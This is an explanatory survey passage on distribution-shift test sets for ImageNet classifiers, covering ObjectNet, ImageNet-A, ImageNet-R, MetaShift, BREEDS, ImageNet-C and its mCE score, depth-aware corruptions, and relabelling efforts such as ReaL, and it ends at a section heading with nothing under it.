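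### The dispute over ObjectNet's accuracy drop

The drop of 40 to 45 points was measured on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, classified only 29% of the images in these classes correctly. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the test mixes two tasks, finding the right object and naming it. Most ImageNet pictures show a single object close up, but an ObjectNet picture may show a teapot among other things on a kitchen counter, and a classifier gets no credit for correctly naming one of the others.

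Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points above the published results. When he ran his own code on both the full pictures and the boxes, the gain was 20 to 30 points. His scores on the full pictures were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not use test-time augmentation, which combines predictions from several altered copies of a picture. The measured gain therefore depends on the evaluation code as well as the cropping. Some classes changed far more than the average, such as bananas, where accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

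*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which introduced a family of models with large-scale pretraining, also reports solid gains from cropping to Borji's boxes. Improvements between models followed the same trend with and without cropping. This suggests that cropping affects the size of the accuracy drop more than it affects comparisons between models, at least within that family.

Cropping can also make a picture harder to classify. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) cut ImageNet pictures into 96,051 tight crops, one per annotated object, which covered a third of the picture on average. Accuracy over all the crops fell by 33.5% for EVA-02 and 32.3% for DINOv3, two strong image models. Widening each crop as far as possible without touching another object's box recovered about 10%. This version left out objects whose boxes overlapped, which may explain some of the recovery. Still, surroundings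 seem to help on ImageNet, where they are typical of the object, while on ObjectNet the other objects in view can distract the model. A like-for-like comparison would crop both test sets in the same way.

ObjectNet can reasonably be scored on the full picture or only on a box around the object. Accuracy on the full picture is closer to what a user would get, because people don't draw boxes around the objects they photograph. Accuracy inside the box is better evidence of whether a network can recognise an object from an odd angle. Borji concluded that a large drop remains, because adding 25 points to the best published result would still not close the gap.

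It is less clear how much of the remaining drop comes from the random rooms, rotations and viewpoints. *ObjectNet* reports that the ResNet-152 did about 15 points better in the best room than in the worst, with gaps of 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. But the analysis ranked the rooms by accuracy separately for each class before averaging over classes. Because the measured accuracies are noisy, this produces a gap even if the room makes no difference. A class has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room. If a network got 30% right in every room, its measured accuracy would still vary between rooms with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the best of four rooms would beat the worst by about 15 points on average. The effect of chance is somewhat smaller in practice because accuracy varies a lot between classes, but it could account for much of the reported gap. Choosing the best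 and worst room on half of the pictures and measuring the gap on the other half would remove this bias.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that ObjectNet is hard for reasons beyond its pictures looking unfamiliar. Retraining the last layer of the ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%, and using 64 per class raised it to only 50%. The dataset's licence otherwise forbids training on ObjectNet.

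### Keeping the photographs that a model gets wrong

Designers of commissioned datasets decide in advance how the photographs will be unusual, whereas ImageNet-A uses models to find difficult photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues first chose 200 ImageNet classes that a person would not easily confuse, leaving out near-identical dog breeds, for example. They downloaded pictures of these classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users post and label wildlife photographs. Two ResNet-50 networks then classified ten crops of every picture. The researchers deleted a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 pictures on the shortlist so that a few common mistakes would not dominate.

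They downloaded 81,413 pictures of dragonflies. The networks' filter left 8,925, and the limit on repeated mistakes reduced these to 1,452. From these they chose 80 by hand, about one in every thousand downloaded, though they could have kept hundreds more with more time. The pictures were free, but graduate students spent several months checking them. The students memorised the class list so they could reject pictures showing more than one class.

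Selecting photographs this way greatly exaggerates how often the filtering model fails. The two networks fail on ImageNet-A because the researchers deleted every photograph the networks got right. A newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.17% on ImageNet-A, but that doesn't mean it would fail on 98% of dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist, because the filter had deleted 89% of those. In the deleted photographs, the networks got at least one crop right or gave the correct class some confidence. Scores on ImageNet-A are therefore weak evidence of how common difficult photographs are.

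The filter can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two equally accurate models, A and B, each misclassify 2,000 of 10,000 photographs, and 1,500 of these mistakes are the same. On a test set of only the 2,000 photographs that A misclassified, A scores 0% and B scores 25%. Filtering with B would reverse the result. The more a new model's mistakes resemble those of the filtering model, the worse it scores, even if it makes no more mistakes overall. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet and found a bend exactly at the ResNet-50's accuracy, which is a sign of the same selection.

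Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues argue that the pictures reveal weaknesses common to many networks, because they also fool models that were not used in the filtering. The evidence for this is good. A ResNet-152 scores 6.1%, and DeiT-small, a transformer with a very different design, scores 19.0%, whereas the researchers estimate that the graduate students scored about 90%. But comparisons between architectures are harder to interpret. Replacing the building blocks of a ResNet-50 with a newer design called Res2Net raised accuracy to 14.6%, but some of that gain may come from making different mistakes than a ResNet-50 rather than fewer mistakes.

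Filtering with several dissimilar models could reduce the problem, though later models would still have an advantage over the ones in the filter. Publishing a random sample of the unfiltered pictures alongside the hard ones would help more. Readers could then compare two models on both sets and see how much of the difference in their scores came from the selection.

### Searching for other styles, or borrowing them

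Because ImageNet leaves out paintings and drawings, searching for them can produce a test set with a large distribution shift. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr, combining class names with words like "cartoon", "origami", "graffiti", "tattoo" and "video game", as in "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers selected the pictures that showed the class, and graduate students then removed those with wrong or multiple labels. A ResNet-50 has an error rate of 63.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes.

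The researchers chose ImageNet-R's classes partly by how many renditions were available, and they found strawberries easier to obtain than radiators. The styles also depend on what people make and post, and an average score over all styles may hide that a model classifies cartoons well but fails on embroidery. Renditions can differ from photographs in more than style. A plush lobster has a different texture and different proportions from a real one, and it may be sitting on a bed. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so good results on both sets are not fully independent evidence.

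Reusing a collection already sorted by style takes less work. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, proposed ImageNet-D because existing test sets were becoming too easy for their methods. Test-time adaptation, which updates a model on the unlabelled test pictures, brought their best error rates down to 17.4% on ImageNet-R and 14.8% on ImageNet-A, not far above the 11.6% that their baseline reached on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They built the harder test set from DomainNet, a collection from domain adaptation research that has the same classes in several styles, such as clipart, paintings and sketches, and matched its classes to ImageNet's. Rusak and several of her co-authors presented ImageNet-D at the 2022 workshop.

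Matching an existing collection's classes to ImageNet's requires no new photographs and few new labels, and if the collection is already sorted by style, it is easy to report a score for each style. But two class lists rarely agree. If the borrowed collection has a single class for dogs, the scoring code has to accept any of ImageNet's 120 breeds as correct, which makes dogs easier to classify than they are on ImageNet. Classes without a counterpart drop out. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures must therefore be computed with the same merged classes, or the change in the task will cause part of the apparent effect of style. The new test set will also contain any labelling mistakes and odd choices of subject from the borrowed collection.

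### Regrouping annotated photographs

Some collections list everything visible in each picture, so researchers can create shifts by sorting the pictures instead of collecting more. *MetaShift* uses Visual Genome, whose cleaned version has 113,018 pictures with labels for 1,702 kinds of object. For each class, it forms one set for every other label, such as cats with a sink or cats with a fence, and drops sets below a minimum size, such as 25 pictures. Labels for general surroundings and attributes such as colour define further sets. The resulting 12,868 sets have about 200 pictures each. The *MetaShift* workshop abstract describes a version for testing ImageNet models that covers 867 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

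Many sets overlap, because a cat beside a sink is usually beside a tap as well. *MetaShift* measures this by dividing the number of pictures that two sets share by the size of the smaller set:

overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

If 40 pictures show a cat with a sink, 100 show a cat with a tap and 30 show all three, the overlap is 30/40, or 0.75. For each class, the sets form the nodes of a graph, and their overlaps are the weights of the edges between them. Weak edges, for example those below 0.1, are removed. Spectral embedding then gives every set a position in space, placing strongly connected sets close together. The straight-line distance between two positions measures the shift between the sets. Two contexts can therefore be close even if they share no pictures, as long as both overlap with the same other contexts.

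In the cat-and-dog example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs and is then tested on 129 pictures of dogs with shelves. The cats in the training data are always on sofas or beds. Four training sets of 400 pictures each take their dogs from contexts at different distances from the shelf pictures. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 84.4% at a distance of 0.44 to 60.5% at 0.71, 35.7% at 1.12 and 24.0% at 1.43. At the largest distance, the model mistook about three quarters of the dogs for cats, presumably because an indoor scene looked more like its training pictures of cats. None of the four special training methods compared did better than 34.1% at that distance.

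Within this task, the distance ranked the shifts correctly by difficulty, but it is not comparable across tasks. In a similar task with elephants and horses, ordinary training still reached 72.9% at a distance of 1.44. Each class has its own graph, so equal distances in different graphs need not mean the same thing.

The test pictures in the original task show only dogs, so a model that always answered "dog" would score 100%. Later versions avoid this. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark to test a method against spurious cues. It trains on cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, then tests on both animals with shelves. Results reported on "MetaShift" are comparable only if the training and test contexts match.

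Regrouping takes little work because the annotations already exist, but any mistakes in them carry over to the sets. If nobody labelled the sink in a picture of a cat, the picture is missing from the set of cats with sinks. Other things also change with the context, since cats on sofas are more often asleep than cats on fences. Because one picture can belong to several sets, anyone who builds a task from them has to remove pictures that appear in both training and test data.

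*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) merged ImageNet's classes into broader ones and kept some of the original classes out of training. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers, for example, and then have to recognise Dalmatians as dogs. The researchers first had to rework the WordNet hierarchy, which groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings" although they look different. They then took all the broad classes at a chosen level of the hierarchy, drew the same number of ImageNet classes for each, and randomly assigned half of those to training and half to testing. Of their four tasks, Entity-13 has 13 broad classes with 20 ImageNet classes in each, and Living-17 has 17 kinds of living thing with four in each.

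Every picture comes from the same collection, so a different camera or labelling procedure cannot explain a drop in accuracy. Most networks lost more than 30 points of accuracy on the unfamiliar subclasses. To check that the tasks were reasonable, the researchers showed people training pictures from two unnamed groups and asked them to sort new pictures into these groups. People lost little accuracy on the unfamiliar subclasses, but they had only two groups to choose from, while the networks had at least 13. The result is therefore better evidence that the tasks make sense to people than of how much people outperform networks.

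BREEDS can't fairly test an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which has already trained on all of these subclasses, Dalmatians included. Testing with BREEDS therefore requires training a new model on the reduced data, whereas ObjectNet and ImageNet-R can be used on downloaded models.

### Changing one factor at a time

Most of these collections differ from the training data in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a model fails. OOD-CV, which Bingchen Zhao and colleagues presented at the workshop, instead uses test photographs that differ in one respect. Its full title in the programme of Zimmermann and colleagues describes it as a test of robustness to "individual nuisances", and it has separate test pictures for unusual poses, shapes, textures, contexts and weather. If a model recognises buses in unusual colours but misses them in snow, its developers know to work on how it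 handles snow.

With real photographs, such a separation can only be approximate. Snow, for example, also hides the road and covers part of the bus. Dataset builders can get closer to a controlled experiment when the camera system records the relevant facts. For their set of shop fronts from Google Street View, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained on 200,000 pictures taken in North America in 2019 with a new type of camera. Each of the four shifted test sets has 10,000 pictures and changes only the year, the country or the camera. Only the move to France hurt accuracy badly. The researchers noticed that French buildings and shop fronts looked different, but they could find no consistent visible signs of the year or camera. The country is a single entry in the records, but it covers many visual differences. Researchers could also keep each copy of the dataset for only 30 days, which limited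 the experiments.

The table compares these approaches. "Realism" here means how closely the pictures resemble what someone might actually give a classifier.

| Route | Control over the shift | Realism | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission photographs (ObjectNet, GeoDE) | High for what the instructions specify | High for the objects, lower for deliberately odd poses | Things that paid volunteers own and can photograph |
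| Keep a model's mistakes (ImageNet-A) | Low; the model decides what counts as hard | Real photographs, but in unrealistic proportions | Weaknesses of the filtering model |
| Search for other styles (ImageNet-R) | Moderate; the style is known, the rest varies | High where users upload art or toys, low for ordinary photography | Subjects that people like to draw and post |
| Map an existing collection (ImageNet-D) | Moderate; depends on how the collection is sorted | Depends on the styles | Choices of the original collectors, and classes that happen to match |
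| Regroup by context (MetaShift) | Moderate; the context is known, pose and size are not | High | Missing annotations, and changes that accompany the context |
| Hold out subclasses (BREEDS) | High for the subclass | High, but no newer or different than ImageNet | ImageNet's own selection of photographs |
| Vary one factor (OOD-CV) | High for the chosen factor, though others may change with it | High | Factors that the builders thought of and could find |

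## Making shifted images by altering, rendering or generating them

A program can add fog to a picture of a bus without changing anything else, which a photographer could not do by taking a second picture. If a classifier's prediction then changes, the fog is the reason. The program can also vary the amount of fog. The foggy picture keeps the label of the original, so nobody has to annotate it.

Altering pictures is convenient, but the altered pictures show the same objects in the same poses as the originals, with the same labelling mistakes, and differ only in ways that someone thought to program. A strong alteration can also make it unfair to judge a classifier by the original label, for example by blurring a small bird until no person could find it.

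### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich programmed 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of each of the 50,000 validation photographs, or 3.75 million pictures. Some corruptions include a random element, so the fog, for example, differs from picture to picture. The corruptions are not fully separate, because the files are lightly compressed JPEGs and a picture with added noise therefore has slight compression damage too.

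Researchers may train on other kinds of altered images, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these 15. Earlier experiments had found that networks trained on one type of blur did not learn to handle other types, so a good score after such training would say little about unfamiliar corruptions. They supply four extra corruptions, one per group, for experiments. (Models trained on the web may have met many of the 15 anyway, which is why LAION-C, from 2025, uses distortions that are rare online.)

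The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption c, one adds up a model's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(model, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

The mCE is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. Here is an example with invented error rates and only two corruptions:

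| Corruption | Network | Error (%) at severities 1 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | AlexNet | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 350 |
| Fog | New model | 30, 36, 42, 48, 54 | 210 |
| Noise | AlexNet | 60, 72, 82, 91, 95 | 400 |
| Noise | New model | 48, 62, 74, 84, 92 | 360 |

The new model's corruption error is 210/350 = 60% for fog and 360/400 = 90% for noise, so its mean corruption error (mCE) is 75%. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

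A model with an mCE of 75% can still lose more accuracy than AlexNet when pictures are corrupted. Suppose AlexNet's error on clean pictures is 40% and the new model's is 20%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's second measure, relative mCE, subtracts each model's clean error at every severity before dividing. For fog, the new model's added error is 210 − 5 × 20 = 110 and AlexNet's is 350 − 5 × 40 = 150, a ratio of 73%. For noise, the ratio is 260/200 = 130%. The relative mCE is the average of the two ratios, about 102%, which is slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%, so the new model makes fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures only because it makes fewer on clean ones.

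Real networks followed a similar pattern. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean pictures fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE did not improve. Still, mCE measures more than clean accuracy. ResNet-18 makes more errors on clean pictures than the VGG-19 network (30.2% against 27.6%) but has a better mCE (84.7% against 88.9%).

The average hides large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's corruption error is 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur at their real-world frequencies, but mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. The separate values are more useful to someone whose camera often loses focus but is never used in snow.

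Image size can also affect comparisons between ImageNet-C and other test sets. ImageNet-C's images come cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, so enlarging them adds no detail. Djolonga and colleagues found that testing at a higher resolution often raised accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A but usually not on ImageNet-C.

### Using the depth of the scene

ImageNet-C blurs a whole picture equally, but when a real camera moves, nearby objects smear more than distant ones. To make such effects depend on distance, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, start from a depth map, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Their formula for fog is

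I(x) = R(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

Here R(x) is the original colour of pixel x, A is the colour of the fog, d(x) is the distance and β sets how thick the fog is. With β = 0.1 per metre, a dog 5 metres away keeps 61% of its original light and a house 30 metres away keeps 5%, so the house almost disappears while the dog stays visible.

To simulate defocus, the program cuts the scene into layers by distance, blurs each according to how far it lies from the chosen focus, and recombines the layers. For motion blur, it turns the picture into a 3D point cloud, moves a virtual camera through it, fills in the gaps that appear behind objects, and combines the resulting views.

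The full set has 20 corruptions. Some, such as new light sources or a plant that blocks the view of a fridge, require a complete 3D model of the scene, which ImageNet photographs do not have. A depth map is easier to get, because the neural network MiDaS can estimate one from a single photograph. In *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition*, Kar, Yeo and Zamir (2022) applied corruptions from the set to ImageNet's validation photographs and presented the result, ImageNet-3DCC, at the workshop. According to their project page, ImageNet-3DCC joined the workshop's benchmark that July.

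To check the realism of their blur, Kar and colleagues made 200 pictures with near or far focus, using their own method and the visual-effects program Adobe After Effects. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. In another test, with 1,280 pictures, errors with estimated depth and with true depth had a correlation of 0.79. The results are encouraging, but After Effects is also a simulation, and the model was estimating the orientation of surfaces rather than naming objects. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with real out-of-focus photographs is still missing, because labelled ones are scarce and expensive.

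Models ranked in roughly the same order on ImageNet-3DCC and ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. ANT, a method that trains networks on noise, had a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C, but Kar and colleagues found them about equal on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helped much more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC. Part of these methods' gains on ImageNet-C may therefore be specific to corruptions that ignore depth.

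### Moving, resizing and turning an object

ObjectNet's photographers changed an object's position by hand, with limited precision. SI-Score does it by cutting and pasting. Djolonga and colleagues cut 614 objects from 62 classes out of a labelled collection, leaving out objects that something else partly covered, and pasted them onto nature photographs. They had removed backgrounds with a prominent animal or person, which would have given the picture a second reasonable label. There were 867 backgrounds, and each object appeared on two of them in three series:

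- Size: the object stands upright in the centre and covers between 1% and 100% of the picture, in steps of 1% (92,884 pictures).
- Location: the object covers 20% of the picture and moves through a grid of 441 positions (479,184 pictures).
- Rotation: the object is in the centre, at one of four sizes and one of 18 angles (39,540 pictures).

To separate sensitivity to location from general accuracy, they divided a network's accuracy at each position by its 95th-percentile accuracy across positions. A network insensitive to location would score about 1 everywhere. Networks with more pretraining data came closer to this, with the largest relative gains near the edges of the picture. The effect was stronger for a larger network. More data also made accuracy more even across rotations and sizes, and the improvement across sizes was greatest for objects that covered 10 to 20% of the picture.

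The series can also reveal opposite strengths that an average would hide. Djolonga and colleagues compared two ResNet-50s that differed only in how they rescale signals between layers, and found that one did better on small objects and the other on large ones. This difference matters more than the models' average scores to someone who wants to recognise distant animals.

SI-Score has far less variety than its 611,608 pictures suggest. They show only 614 objects, about ten per class, so an odd-looking toaster can affect hundreds of pictures in the same way. Estimates of sampling error should treat the object, not the picture, as the independent unit. Pasted objects also have unnatural edges and lighting. Because these flaws are present at every position, they distort a comparison between the centre and the corner less than they distort accuracy itself. (Another workshop contribution, by Kurscheidt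 and Hein, tested simple translations of the image.)

### Turning photographs into cartoons and drawings

ImageNet-R has real cartoons, but only for 200 classes, and people had to find and check them. *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing* (Salvador and Oberman, 2022) instead converts ImageNet photographs automatically. It makes the cartoons with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real examples. It makes the drawings with a simpler image-processing method that imitates coloured pencil.

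Salvador and Oberman report top-1 accuracy for eight networks, six of which appear here with rounded figures:

| Network | Original photographs | As cartoons | As pencil drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.1% | 15.5% |
| VGG-19-BN | 74.2% | 49.6% | 20.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 69.0% | 46.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.3% | 69.0% | 44.6% |

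Pencil drawings are much harder than cartoons for every network. ResNet-50's accuracy falls by 22 points on cartoons and 52 on drawings. Accuracy on both sets broadly rises with ImageNet accuracy, but VGG-19-BN and DenseNet-121, which are almost equal on ImageNet, differ by about seven points on each set. ViT-B/16, a transformer, beats ConvNeXt-S on drawings despite a lower ImageNet score. Eight networks are too few to fit a reliable trend, but these differences are a reason to test more.

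The automatic filter changes colours and textures but keeps the photograph's outlines, perspective and background, whereas a human cartoonist might give a lobster huge eyes, stand it upright and leave out most of its legs. Because the same lobster appears before and after filtering, the cause of a drop in accuracy is clearer than on ImageNet-R. But a network that classifies filtered photographs accurately may still fail on cartoons drawn by people.

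### Replacing one region

Every corruption in ImageNet-C affects the whole picture, but the programme of Zimmermann and colleagues also included two contributions about changes to one region. ImageNet-Patch, by Maura Pintor and colleagues, concerns adversarial patches, which are small image fragments optimised to make classifiers fail. The test places ready-made patches on ImageNet pictures and measures how much accuracy drops. If a patch is designed to produce a particular wrong class, one can also measure how often the classifier switches to that class. "Evaluating Model Robustness to Patch Perturbations", by Jindong Gu, Volker Tresp and Yao Qin, examined local changes more generally, which can include both ordinary damage, such as noise in one region, and deliberately misleading content.

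An adversarial patch may cause an error just by covering the object. Testing a plain patch of the same size in the same place shows how much accuracy is lost to covering alone. If accuracy is 80% without a patch, 76% with a plain one and 50% with an adversarial one, covering part of the picture explains 4 of the 30 lost points.

The measurement also differs from mCE, which describes average performance under corruptions chosen without regard to any model. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, and a fixed set of patches can only give an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a classifier that resists all of them may still fail on a patch optimised for it. However, fixed patches give every classifier the same test and require little more computation than an ordinary evaluation.

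### Rendering and generating whole scenes

Researchers can also render the entire picture instead of editing a photograph. PUG, a family of datasets that researchers at Meta released in 2023, uses Unreal Engine, software for making video games. The program places a 3D model of an object in a virtual scene and sets the object's size and texture, the background, the camera angle and the light separately. The label comes from the 3D model, and the renderer draws shadows and reflections that a pasted object would lack. One of the datasets uses classes from ImageNet, so researchers can test existing classifiers on it. But someone must make or buy a 3D model of every object, and Kar and colleagues warn that results from such simulators may not generalise to real pictures.

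Diffusion models generate images without 3D models. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. To make the 2024 dataset ImageNet-D, researchers used prompts that pair an object with an unusual background, texture or material. They kept pictures that several classifiers got wrong and asked people to check them. This dataset is different from the ImageNet-D that Rusak and colleagues built from DomainNet.

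The check is essential because a diffusion model does not always draw what the prompt names. A prompt for a wooden kettle on a beach may produce a jug. Keeping only the hard pictures increases the share that show the wrong object. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 generated pictures show the wrong object, and that a classifier misses the supposed label on all 50. It also misclassifies 190 (20%) of the 950 correct pictures. Wrong pictures are only 5% of the original set but 21% of the 240 apparent mistakes. If human checkers reject 90% of the wrong pictures and accidentally reject 10% of the right ones, 5 wrong and 171 right pictures remain, and the share of wrong pictures falls to about 3%.

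People are less reliable at spotting pictures that show the right object but have small artefacts, such as a repeated texture or a handle that blends into the background. A checker may reasonably accept a kettle with a strange handle, even if the handle causes the classifier to fail. Stricter checkers may reject unusual but correct objects, which makes the test easier.

It can help to make a control set of pictures of kettles in ordinary kitchens, using the same generator and human check but without selecting for mistakes. If a classifier gets 85% of real kettles right, 75% of generated kettles in kitchens and 55% of generated kettles on beaches, the generator may account for ten points of the drop and the beach for another twenty. The beach pictures must also be chosen without selecting for mistakes, or the comparison will exaggerate the effect of the background.

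### Whether robustness carries over to real photographs

Synthetic test sets are easy to make, so researchers often use them as a substitute for natural shifts. This works only if models that do well on one also do well on the other. Taori and colleagues tested this with effective robustness, which removes the part of a model's score that its ImageNet accuracy predicts. For each model with special training or extra data, they computed effective robustness under corruptions and on ImageNet-V2. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. With adversarial attacks in place of corruptions, the correlation was −0.05.

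A low correlation was partly to be expected on ImageNet-V2, because hardly any models lie far from the trend there and much of the remaining deviation is sampling noise. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts they examined, and no single synthetic test predicted all natural shifts well. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors of robustness on new datasets, yet models trained on these corruptions showed no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

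Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether a better choice of corruptions would predict robustness to natural shifts more accurately. They began with 40 candidates and measured how much each pair overlaps. Two corruptions overlap if training on either one also helps with the other. For example, a network might keep 50% of its clean accuracy on blurred pictures, but 90% if trained on blur and 60% if trained on noise. Training on noise adds 10 points and training on blur adds 40, a ratio of 0.25. The overlap score is the average of this ratio and the corresponding ratio for noisy pictures, or zero if that average is negative.

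Clustering the 40 corruptions by these scores produced six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. As a check, Laugros and colleagues measured the accuracy drops of 21 models under every corruption. The average correlation between two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and 0.10 across categories.

They then drew thousands of random selections of corruptions and correlated the models' average drop on each selection with their drop on five natural test sets. The mean correlation was 0.67 with six corruptions from two categories, 0.72 with six corruptions from six categories, and 0.75 with three from each of the six. Uneven selections did worse. Neither ImageNet-C nor its companion ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay stable under tiny changes, averaged above about 0.70. The gain over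 these two benchmarks came from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The older benchmarks predicted the drop on ImageNet-V2 better, with correlations of at least 0.86 compared with 0.79, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

Taori and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.24 for almost the same comparison, corruptions against ImageNet-V2. I think the different measures explain much of this disagreement. Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, which is not adjusted for the trend. More accurate models tend to lose fewer points under both kinds of shift, which alone produces a correlation. Laugros and colleagues say that their models had comparable accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the models range from a ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101, which usually differ by ten points or more on ImageNet. The two studies also used different models, so only a reanalysis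 with effective robustness could resolve the disagreement.

The improvement from selecting corruptions is also small for a study of 21 models. With 21 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.87. Comparing benchmarks on the same models is more precise than this interval suggests, but the result needs to be replicated with other models. It is more credible because the categories came entirely from synthetic data, so Laugros and colleagues did not tune them to the natural test sets.

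Djolonga and colleagues tested how well robustness scores identify which of 12 families a model belongs to. Across 39 models, adding scores on altered ImageNet pictures to ImageNet accuracy improved identification very little. Adding scores on separately collected pictures or video helped more, though still not much. This fits the negative result better than the positive one, at least for general comparisons between models.

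Synthetic substitutes are best justified when the corruption imitates a specific problem that users will have. For example, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 1,000 blurry photographs and found that performance on simulated blur tracked performance on the real ones. Someone building a camera for foggy roads could run the same check with a few hundred real foggy photographs. If models rank similarly on real and simulated fog, even after adjusting for ordinary accuracy, the simulation can supply the severities and rare objects that the real photographs lack.

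## Checking that each image shows what its label says

If a picture's label is wrong, a model that recognises the object correctly loses a point. The call for submissions to Shift Happens, a 2022 workshop, therefore required that the labels in labelled test sets make sense to a human reviewer, and that pictures in test sets for out-of-distribution detection show no objects from known classes. Many well-known test sets would fail these requirements. About 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, and in two popular out-of-distribution detection sets, more than half of the pictures contain something from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

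### Several objects, overlapping classes and wrong labels

Every ImageNet picture has one label, but many pictures show objects from several classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes a picture labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. The label typically reflects the search term that brought up the picture, so it may not name the most prominent object.

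When a picture shows several objects, a model can gain accuracy by learning which one ImageNet's labels tend to name. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) imagined a classifier that recognises everything in a picture and names one of the objects at random. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor and a keyboard, it would match the label about 30% of the time. Two strong networks matched it 71% of the time, so they had evidently learned this labelling habit.

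Some classes overlap so much that no classifier could separate them. ImageNet has one class for laptops and another for notebook computers. When Kisel and colleagues ran an OpenCLIP model on training pictures labelled "laptop", it classified 36% of them as "laptop" and 45% as "notebook". ImageNet also has separate classes for "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the pictures in that class show ordinary sunglasses.

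Other labels are wrong. The workers who checked ImageNet's pictures saw one proposed class at a time, without similar classes for comparison, so someone might accept a school bus as a "passenger car". The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, South American wild cats and many tigers. In the validation set, all the pictures labelled "canoe" show kayaks.

A shifted test set that uses ImageNet's class list inherits the overlapping classes, even if all its photographs are new.

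### The ReaL labels of 2020

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set and called the result ReaL, for "Reassessed Labels". Annotators can't keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the researchers first used models to shortlist labels for each picture. To choose the models, they had five experts label 256 pictures and then searched 19 models for the best small group. Together, six models produced 97% of the labels the experts had accepted, with an average of 7.4 candidate labels per picture.

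The researchers kept the original label without review if all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 pictures to check. Five crowd workers examined each one, with up to eight candidate labels on the screen at once, and answered "yes" or "no" to a candidate only if they were 95% sure. A statistical model estimated how often each worker made mistakes and combined the answers accordingly. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth worker's answer, because it partly reflected information from expert websites. The process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which had no labels left.

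ReaL accuracy is the share of the remaining pictures for which a model's top prediction is among the accepted labels. The original ImageNet labels score only 90.0%, and two of the models, NoisyStudent and BiT-L, scored higher (90.55% and 90.54%). These two were nearly equal in ReaL accuracy, although NoisyStudent was 0.8 points ahead on the original labels. Each additional point on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. This suggests that some of the later progress came from fitting peculiarities of the original labels.

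Keeping the labels that the models agreed on halved the work, but it can let errors through. Models can learn a mistake from ImageNet's training labels and then agree with the same mistake in the validation set, so nobody checks the image.

### Experts review a model's remaining mistakes

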